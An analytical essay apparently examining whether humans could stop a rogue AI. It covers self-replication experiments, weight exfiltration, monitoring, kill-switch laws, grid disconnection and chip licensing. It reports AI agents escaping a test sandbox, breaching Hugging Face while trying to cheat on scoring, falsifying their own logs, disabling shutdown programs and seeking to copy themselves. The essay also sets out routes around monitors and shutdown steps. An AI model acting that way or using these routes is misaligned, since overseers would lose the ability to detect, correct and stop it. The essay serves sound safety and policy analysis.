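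The size of leading models and the security around them are further barriers to escape. At one gigabit per second, a 1,050 GB file would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes to copy. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers holding its weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take nearly ten days, giving its security staff far more time to notice. Air and colleagues accept that a rogue leading model would have to get its own weights out or recreate them, and that it might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than the models in their experiment.

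An escaped copy could still end up on a machine too weak to run it well. To generate each token, a computer has to read the weights that token uses, and if the model's weights don't fit in fast memory, it has to fetch them from disk. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, Moonshot's model with about a trillion parameters, uses some 32 billion. At one byte per parameter, reading those from a disk at 5 GB per second would take more than six seconds per token, so a thousand-word reply would take over two hours. The copy would have survived, but at that speed it could hardly outwit a response team.

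### Smaller models and what they give up

These obstacles are mostly smaller for smaller models. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model has about 119 GB of weights and ran on two accelerators that cost between $5 and $8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one, at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 for a year of continuous use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a top-end gaming graphics card can run a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-27B is well below that size, though Air and colleagues tested it on a data-centre chip.

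The larger Qwen model did worse at copying itself than the smaller, newer one, so size is an unreliable guide to ability on this task. If each new generation gets the same results from less hardware, more existing machines will be able to host a dangerous model. The number will also rise as people buy more accelerators.

But P2 has to be true of the same AI as P1, which describes a capable opponent that can plan and work around countermeasures. In 2026, the models that can run almost anywhere are not the most capable ones. Using Qwen3.6-27B as evidence that an AI can spread, and a far larger model as evidence that it would be a formidable opponent, shows only that two different AIs each meet half the description. If small models keep improving, one that fits on a single chip in a few years may match today's most capable models, but defenders will have better models by then too.

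The experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests how the two could occur together sooner. A large model running in its developer's data centre installed a smaller model on another machine. Air and colleagues therefore mention substituting another model, or training a small one to imitate a large one, as ways a capable system might get around the obstacle of its own size. If the developer then shut down the large model, the small ones would keep running, though they would be less capable than the large model and might not share its goals.

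These success rates don't show that a model would do this unprompted, because the researchers instructed it to. In other experiments, some models have tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under pressure or told them they were about to be replaced. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. But a person could instruct a model to copy itself, and criminals and states already release software that spreads by itself.

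### What a kill switch could still reach

Replication has come up in the debate on the kill-switch bill in the US Congress. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, thinks no existing technical measure can guarantee that a kill switch would work, according to *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, HeadTopics' summary of a Guardian article. He especially doubts that one would work against a model that copies itself across internet-connected household devices and needs no data centre.

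His first point is hard to dispute if we take "guarantee" strictly. Whether the household example works depends on the size of the model. A home computer with a top-end graphics card might run a model like Qwen3.6-27B, but a thermostat or a television has far too little memory. The 1.05-trillion-parameter model would have to be split among dozens of home computers, connected thousands of times more slowly than the parts of a server, and the model would stall whenever somebody switched one off.

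Other recent warnings are forecasts. Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes a 2026 study in which METR said it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, expects a large number of hacking incidents in 2027 and thinks some could involve self-replicating AI worms or agents loose on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute shares the worry that capabilities could outrun human control, but calls itself "highly uncertain" about the pace.

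For the largest models, a kill switch that covered the companies with big stocks of accelerators would reach most of the places where a copy could run at a useful speed. Those companies could cut off a suspicious customer or stop a server without having to find every computer in the world. Covering them would not be enough for a small open-weight model, which could also run on machines owned by universities, small firms and gamers.

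## Recognising the emergency and deciding in time

A company that owns a large stock of accelerators can stop a stray copy of an AI in minutes if somebody tells it which server to shut down. P3 is the claim that this warning will come too late. People first have to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to an AI, work out whose AI it is and decide what to do. Then they have to carry out the decision, perhaps on machines with many owners in several countries.

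Each stage has its own causes of delay. Detection takes longer when harmful activity looks like ordinary work or happens where nobody is watching. Attribution takes longer when several organisations each hold part of the evidence and don't know they are investigating the same thing. Decisions take longer when the person who sees the evidence has no authority to act on it, when the law is unclear about who may order a shutdown, or when acting would hurt customers or the public. Carrying out a decision takes longer when it involves more machines and owners. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide dates for some of these delays.

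### The Hugging Face timeline

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had left some safeguards off to see what the models could do, and it ran them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

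| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
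| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
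| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models that did most of the damage |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to learn that its own agents were behind it, or about eight weeks counting from the first sighting in late May.

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the attack began, so detection was not the main problem. The responders on 27 June even identified the message board. But a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so they had an innocent explanation, and it was partly true. The people who led the response on 5 July did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another or why that mattered. OpenAI has since said that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

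At Hugging Face, an AI system that sifts security alerts flagged the intrusion. To reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. The company says its AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours, where this would usually take days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

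Finding out who was responsible took longer. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Its disclosure suggested that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules or used an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both guesses assumed a human attacker, and both were wrong. The two companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents when they compared evidence and found that login credentials OpenAI had recovered from the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face was still correcting its account of other organisations' roles on 30 July.

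OpenAI took nine days after identifying the responsible models to shut them all down, even though they were running on its own machines (case A). It stopped the tests almost immediately, and by 23 July staff had reported that every job involving that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI might have moved faster if it had thought the models were trying to survive, but it would still have had to know that the extra version existed.

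### What the incidents leave unmeasured

The other incident took far longer to come to light. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health-data portal. The case concerned Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent gained access on 18 June, and the news reached the government 84 days later, on 10 September. We can't tell from those dates whether most of the delay came from noticing the access, understanding it or passing on the news, but they show how long a government can go without knowing that an AI has been in its systems. Hugging Face had at least noticed its intruder, which gave OpenAI something to compare its evidence with.

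Neither incident was an attempt to take power. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. Many of the agents also stopped on schedule, which an AI trying to keep itself running would not have done. By the morning of 12 July they had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators the investigators could identify, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

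Such an AI would also have more reason to hide. At least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful alterations, all of them small. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and largely disregarded human readers. If an AI falsified its records to mislead people, attribution could take much longer than nine days.

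However, OpenAI had not used its best monitoring on these tests, although it already used AI to read its models' written reasoning in much of its other work. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough to prevent the attack. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the behaviour the monitors would have had to catch, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their work.

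The nine-day delay occurred at a poorly prepared organisation, with agents that were hardly hiding. Better monitoring would shorten the delay and deliberate concealment would lengthen it, but nobody has measured their combined effect. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. If it is, responders will get little practice before they face an AI that hides well.

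### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND had already rehearsed a much worse emergency in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In each two-hour session, players took the parts of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. Officials filled all 11 places in the last session but only one of 12 in the session before.

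The story began with a huge cyberattack on the United States that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world. Players had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents did not communicate.

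In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to counter possible Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close help at the same time, so wrongly blaming China could have destroyed the cooperation needed against the real attacker.

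Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could begin responding in these ways before it had finished working out who was responsible, which weakens P3 a little. But the players did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down, and they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

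Players still struggled to respond once they knew that an AI was responsible. In every session they wanted to counterattack but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one session, some players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate anything. In two sessions, players discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible against an AI that had spread so far.

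That last opinion is weak evidence for the pessimist's case, because RAND's script set how far the AI had spread. However well the players chose in the first turn, they faced the same catastrophe in the second. The script also withheld the attacker's identity at first, so attribution was bound to matter, and then revealed it after a week whether or not real investigators could have found it. (OpenAI and Hugging Face took slightly longer, and they were cooperative companies with no reason to suspect each other of an act of war.) Vermeer is also one of the four authors, so the exercise is not fully independent of his paper. Smith and colleagues claim only that the exercise shows what information, capabilities and plans officials would want, and the agreement among four different groups is some evidence of that.

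### An international shutdown that came too late

Players in another exercise, held in Washington, shut down AI worldwide but still lost. They included well-known AI thinkers and current and former government officials, and they worked from AI 2027, a published scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to one participant, the AI went rogue too conspicuously for anyone to miss. The players took a few months to agree on an international shutdown and have the world's AI servers unplugged. By then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers, and most of the players judged that it would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone else. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped them find it.

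In this story, recognition and decision went well, but carrying out the decision took too long. The delay is plausible, since OpenAI needed days to find every version of one family of models on its own machines. But the figure of a few months was an assumption in a game, and so was the survivor's ability to do anything useful on the remaining hardware. The players declared themselves beaten because of their beliefs about superintelligence, and a group with other beliefs might have called the same position a win.

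### False alarms and the price of waiting

People could avoid most of the delay by stopping AI systems at the first suspicion, but they would then stop a great many harmless ones. Decision theory gives a simple rule for this trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the harm from a needless shutdown, and *L* the loss that a prompt shutdown would prevent if the alert is real. Stopping is worthwhile when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

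If the loss that pausing an experiment might prevent (*L*) is 999 times the harm done by a needless pause (*C*), pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of real trouble is above 0.1 per cent. If shutting down a country's data centres would prevent a loss only three times as great as the harm done by a needless shutdown, the government should wait until the chance is above 25 per cent.

Real alerts may well fall between those two thresholds. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of tests. Suppose ten out of 50,000 agents were dangerous, and a monitor caught half of those ten but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless agents. It would raise about 55 alerts, five of them real, so each alert would have about a 9 per cent chance of being right. That chance would easily justify pausing an experiment but would be far too low to justify shutting down a country.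 These numbers are invented, but catching half is a reasonable guess. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

Waiting for better evidence usually pushes *p* up or down, which makes the decision easier. But if the AI is spreading, waiting also reduces the loss that a shutdown can still prevent and increases the number of machines to shut down. So *L* falls, *C* rises, and the threshold rises while the evidence is coming in. The replication experiment by Air and colleagues suggests how quickly this could happen. If each copy produced another every eleven hours, one copy would become about 20 in two days and about 800,000 in nine. A shortage of suitable machines would stop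 the growth long before it reached that number, but there would still be far fewer machines to shut down on the second day than on the ninth.

If a rogue AI could kill everyone, *L* is so large that, for a single decision, any suspicion at all justifies a shutdown. But if a government shut down essential services over every faint suspicion, companies and the public would soon stop complying, and the shutdown would then fail when it was needed. False alarms can also slow the defenders directly, as Hugging Face discovered when commercial models mistook its investigators for attackers.

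OpenAI's new rule is at the less disruptive end of this range. OpenAI pages staff at any hour when its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity in question unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, responders looked into an alert and let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need positive evidence that it was safe to continue.

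OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. That is about as long as the models in Air and colleagues' experiment took to set up one working copy. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, and it reported significant expense and research delays as a result.

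The rule makes P3 doubtful for case A, at least when the monitoring works and staff follow the rule. It doesn't weaken P3 for stray copies, because OpenAI can neither monitor nor pause them. P3 is strongest in case C, where the harm from switching off essential services raises the threshold for acting.

### Agreement between states

A government can order a shutdown only on its own territory, and copies of the AI in other countries would keep running. The government would also suffer the harm from the shutdown alone, while rivals kept their AI systems and might take advantage of its weakness. The players in RAND's exercise worried about this and asked for ways to deter other states from attacking in the meantime. In every session they said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and that a back channel set up beforehand would help.

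The two governments took a step in that direction the following year. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept the dispute over chip exports out of it. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September that the countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. Both statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, but neither defines an incident or commits anyone to shutting anything down.

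The definition could decide whether the channel is useful in the early days of an emergency. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in would probably not count under that standard. A low threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms, and a rival might see a false alarm as a trick to make it switch off its systems.

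Triolo added that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without this requirement, the channel could not have helped with the Hugging Face attack before 20 July, when OpenAI found out, and even then Washington might have had nothing to pass on.

By mid-November the governments had made little visible progress. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and that the leaders would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen around 18 and 19 November. A week after his speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported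 that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

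## Switching off data centres and their electricity

If a warning does arrive in time and everyone agrees about what it means, the obvious way to stop the AI is to turn off the computers it runs on. According to P4, each available tool is unreliable against an AI that has spread. Switching off machines should be the best of these tools, at least while the AI is on known machines (case A), because the people who want to stop it can get into the building.

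### Many switches with many owners

AI has no equivalent of the single button that usually stops a machine on a factory floor. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from the Georgetown centre that Helen Toner runs, describes possible switches at many levels, from chips and buildings to the networks and software through which an AI acts. Each level has at least one owner, meaning whoever has the technical control to shut it down. The owner may not be the company that developed the AI.

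A switch at any level can also be narrow or broad. A network company can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Broader actions do more harm to people who have nothing to do with the AI.

Cutting the power to an average very large American data centre to stop one copy of an AI would switch off about 2,300 times as much load as necessary. Harvard researchers led by Gianluca Guidi found that 403 of these data centres used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in the year to April 2025, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S.* That is an average of about 23 megawatts (MW) each, while a server able to run a trillion-parameter model draws about 10 kilowatts.

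The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can restrict the account or block the address without other customers noticing. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to use broader switches together. Feldgoise and colleagues say that before acting, responders need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that the action worked. OpenAI's staff got this check wrong at first when they shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack.

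### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed study of cutting off electricity to stop an AI. It arranges the possible responses in order of escalation, with disconnection from the grid last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
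|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the AI from the network voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts or digital keys that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
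| 4. Shut down the site | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force other companies to cut the site's network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and the site's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

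Colgan and colleagues already see signs of trouble with the first two steps. Agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and some have obtained credentials that their operators did not know about. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes other experiments in which some models altered or disabled the program that was due to shut them down, so they could finish their task. A software switch is weak if the AI can edit it. Steps 4 and 6 are attractive because a person can cut the power to a server without the AI's cooperation.

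Colgan and colleagues argue that failures at the six steps would not be independent, so the steps don't amount to six separate chances to stop a rogue AI. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the AI might have turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control. A capable AI could cause all of these failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Such an AI would be trying to cause several at once, so it would take little bad luck for them to coincide.

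This gives a reason to expect the tools to fail together, which is part of what C1 needs. But the argument is much stronger before people recognise the emergency. False records can keep a site manager from learning that anything is wrong, and until the manager finds out, the manager has no reason to carry out step 4 and the utility has no reason to carry out step 6. Once the manager is convinced there is an emergency, false records can't keep the servers running. The AI would then have to stop the manager some other way, such as through threats or a compromised control system, and each of those is harder than going unnoticed.

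### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable hardware, with no developer able to shut down the software. They don't base their case on a threat to civilisation because officials facing one might ignore the legal obstacles.

In their example, a mid-sized firm obtains a licence to run a leading developer's closed model privately and trains it further for commercial hacking. The resulting agent runs on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the machines, so step 3 fails. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing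 account. Nobody has a full list of them, so step 2 fails too. The agent starts extracting payments that look like consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders. Meanwhile it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

The example falls between cases A and B. Records show who rents the machines, but the developer has no more control over them than over a stolen copy. The building's operator could switch off only the firm's servers, which would be far less disruptive than cutting off every tenant on the site. This would also stop the agent in all the organisations at once, since a model that isn't running can't use stolen credentials. The organisations would still have to cancel those credentials and remove anything the agent had left behind before someone else used them.

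But the operator sees only a customer who pays on time. It may have no right to inspect what the servers are doing, and it could face a lawsuit if it switched them off by mistake. In this example, switching off the servers is physically easy, but the operator lacks the information and authority to do it.

Colgan and colleagues assume, however, that the agent can't quickly set itself up somewhere else. They think a shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can move before people detect it and order one. The assumption is less likely to hold in their own example than in a developer's data centre, where the developer can limit outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights. In their example, a mid-sized firm is responsible for protecting the rented machines that hold them.

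### Why a data centre keeps running without the grid

A data centre that loses its grid connection normally keeps working. Batteries take over immediately. They can power the computers through a disturbance lasting a fraction of a second or, in a longer power cut, until a backup generator starts. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries.

This equipment operated during two accidents in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reviews the first in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a protective device on a high-voltage line failed. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, left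 the grid. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) reports that this demand came from 60 of the more than 200 data centres in the area.

The sites' own protective equipment had moved them to backup power; the utility had not disconnected any of them. Some of this equipment was set to switch a site to backup after three dips within a minute and keep it there until somebody reconnected it by hand, which surprised the grid's operators. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

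The second accident came on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Just before eight in the morning, a mechanical failure put another Virginian line out of service. About 3,800 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup without warning, according to PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states. PJM said it was the largest event of this kind it had experienced. An Amazon engineer explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that such an event counts as a success inside the data centre, because the computers keep running without losing a transaction.

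In both accidents the computers had no grid power, much as they would under a shutdown order, and they kept running, though neither accident tested such an order. In 2024 they ran this way for hours, and data centres can do so for longer. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) mentions a small Virginian site that had to rely on diesel generators when its gas turbines were out of action for 24 hours.

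Backup power can also fail. Fortune (2026) reported in August that rapid swings in AI data centres' power use were making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out early. Some sites might therefore stop running soon after losing grid power, but nobody planning an emergency shutdown could count on it.

American officials can already move data centres off the grid in an emergency, though the purpose is to free up electricity for other customers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had authorised three electricity companies and grid operators to tell data centres and other large customers to start their backup generators during a winter storm. He put the capacity of such generators at 35 gigawatts (GW), about a third of the demand on PJM's grid on the morning of the 2026 accident. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that in July PJM warned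 data centres to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, but it never had to give the instruction. Data centres can accept these measures because their computers stay on.

Energy policy is also making some data centres less dependent on the grid. Ireland's regulator requires new ones to provide their own generating capacity. In the United States, Axios cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply. Disconnecting those sites from the grid would do little, but many would still need fuel from outside, which gives governments some influence. New Mexico's top land official, for example, rejected a gas pipeline for a planned 2.5 GW campus. That campus had not yet been built, however, and an official trying to stop a running AI would have much less time.

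Cutting off data centres can also disturb the grid. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so when a large block of demand disappears, power stations briefly produce too much and the frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026, the first group of data centres to disconnect raised the voltage so much that a second group disconnected too. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reported flickering power in homes from Washington to Chicago. A utility that disconnected one set of sites could therefore lose others that had nothing to do with the emergency.

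But PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30, even though it had no warning and had lost nearly 4 per cent of its demand. It reported no significant effect on reliability. Operators should be able to disconnect a single site with little trouble if they reduce the output of power stations at the same time. Disconnecting all the largest sites at once would be much riskier. The 403 sites in Guidi's study together drew about 9.4 GW on average, two and a half times what PJM lost, and Guidi says the country now has more than twice as many sites.

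### Who could order a shutdown

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, and the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". They give five reasons an order could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the AI, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

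This conclusion covers only what American officials may do within existing law. In a grave enough emergency they might act first and defend themselves in court afterwards, as Colgan and colleagues recognise. But employees of utilities and data-centre companies would have to carry out the order, and they might well ask for something in writing before disconnecting a customer.

Lawmakers have begun trying to settle who has the authority to order a shutdown. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of powerful systems to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to limit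 or disable a system. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

In September the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would also require a shutdown mechanism but, according to Világgazdaság, would leave control of it mainly to the developers. The House bill would give the government great power over private companies, but Kennedy's would rely on companies that are racing one another to build stronger models.

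The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September setting up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch, among other options. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch. His order starts a study of how California might get developers to build shutdown mechanisms, but it does not create a power to switch anything off.

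Neither congressional bill had become law by mid-November, when Feldgoise and colleagues described the American plans as proposals. The House bill had stalled by September, according to The Indian Express. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason it was very unlikely that officials could use such a law in time to stop an intrusion. He also warned that companies might treat the legal minimum as the standard and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed applies to government orders more than to the duty to maintain a working switch, because a developer could use the switch as soon as its own staff saw trouble.

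Complying with that duty would not have revealed some of the incidents that the bill's supporters cite. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, Anthropic reviewed its security tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. Anthropic could presumably have stopped the tests at any time, but it hadn't known there was a reason to.

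Colgan and colleagues instead complain that the proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. In their example of the leased machines, an order to the original developer would be useless because the developer has no control over the agent. An order to the firm would help only if the law covered companies that modify other people's models and the firm complied. The building's operator could act, but the House bill, at least as Reason describes it, gives the government power over AI companies.

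Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds the proposals unclear on when a shutdown would be justified, what would be shut off, and even who would decide. The first point bears on false alarms, because a law has to settle how much evidence an official needs before ordering a shutdown.

The British government has declined to create a switch, Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The remark in the headline refers to superintelligences "created in the US", and its point is that a British switch would not protect Britain from an AI on American machines. That is true, and every country's switch has the same limit, but it is hardly a reason for a government to go without a way to stop a dangerous AI in a data centre on its own territory. British and American switches could also work together,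 since an American shutdown would leave any copies in Britain running.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers propose building an off switch into AI chips themselves. In the usual design, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, a digitally signed message that permits it to run for a fixed time or do a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, tracks its use, and stops or slows down sharply when the licence runs out, unless its owner has obtained another. The idea comes mainly from debates about export controls, where the aim is to stop smuggled chips from working for long. If a rogue AI were using certain chips, the issuer could refuse to renew their licences.

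This would get around several of the obstacles to cutting the power, because a licence expires even if the data centre has diesel generators or is in another country. The AI would also stop unless somebody renewed the licence, whereas an ordinary switch leaves it running until somebody acts. Security specialists already use the same principle in software. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular told IT Brew that companies should give AI agents credentials that expire after a set time, so that they "don't operate in perpetuity".

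How quickly licensing could stop an AI depends on how long each licence lasts. With 30-day licences and renewal dates spread evenly over the month, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the issuer decided to stop it. With one-day licences the average would fall to 12 hours, but a day-long fault at the issuer could stop all the licensed chips in the world and the services that depend on them.

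The issuer would also have to know which chips the AI was using. It could refuse every renewal until owners accounted for their machines, but this would amount to a general shutdown of AI. The issuer would hold a great deal of power, since it could disable data centres belonging to competitors or other countries. Governments outside the United States might refuse to buy chips that Washington could switch off. Criminals, hostile states and perhaps a rogue AI would all have reason to steal the key that signs the licences.

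Licensing would also become useful only gradually, as owners replaced the millions of accelerators already in use. New software might add licensing to some of these chips, but their owners would have to install it, and anyone with physical access to a chip can try to tamper with it. Some hardware controls are closer to use. IT Brew mentions Sentry, launched by Nvidia on 28 September 2026, which aims to monitor agents and quarantine any that go outside their boundaries. Sentry could help a company control its own agents, but letting an outsider stop machines whose owner refuses to act would require much more.

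### How far large, visible sites help

Even so, P4 may be too pessimistic about machines and electricity. Leading AI models run mostly in large data centres that need land, cooling, planning permission and a connection to the grid. People can copy a model's weights in hours, but they can't move a data centre that quickly or hide one easily. Governments could require a tested shutdown procedure before they let a large site connect. Some utilities already have rules that depend on what a customer computes. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Québec, has separate conditions for cryptocurrency mining and can change what a customer owes if it finds mining at a site connected for another purpose.

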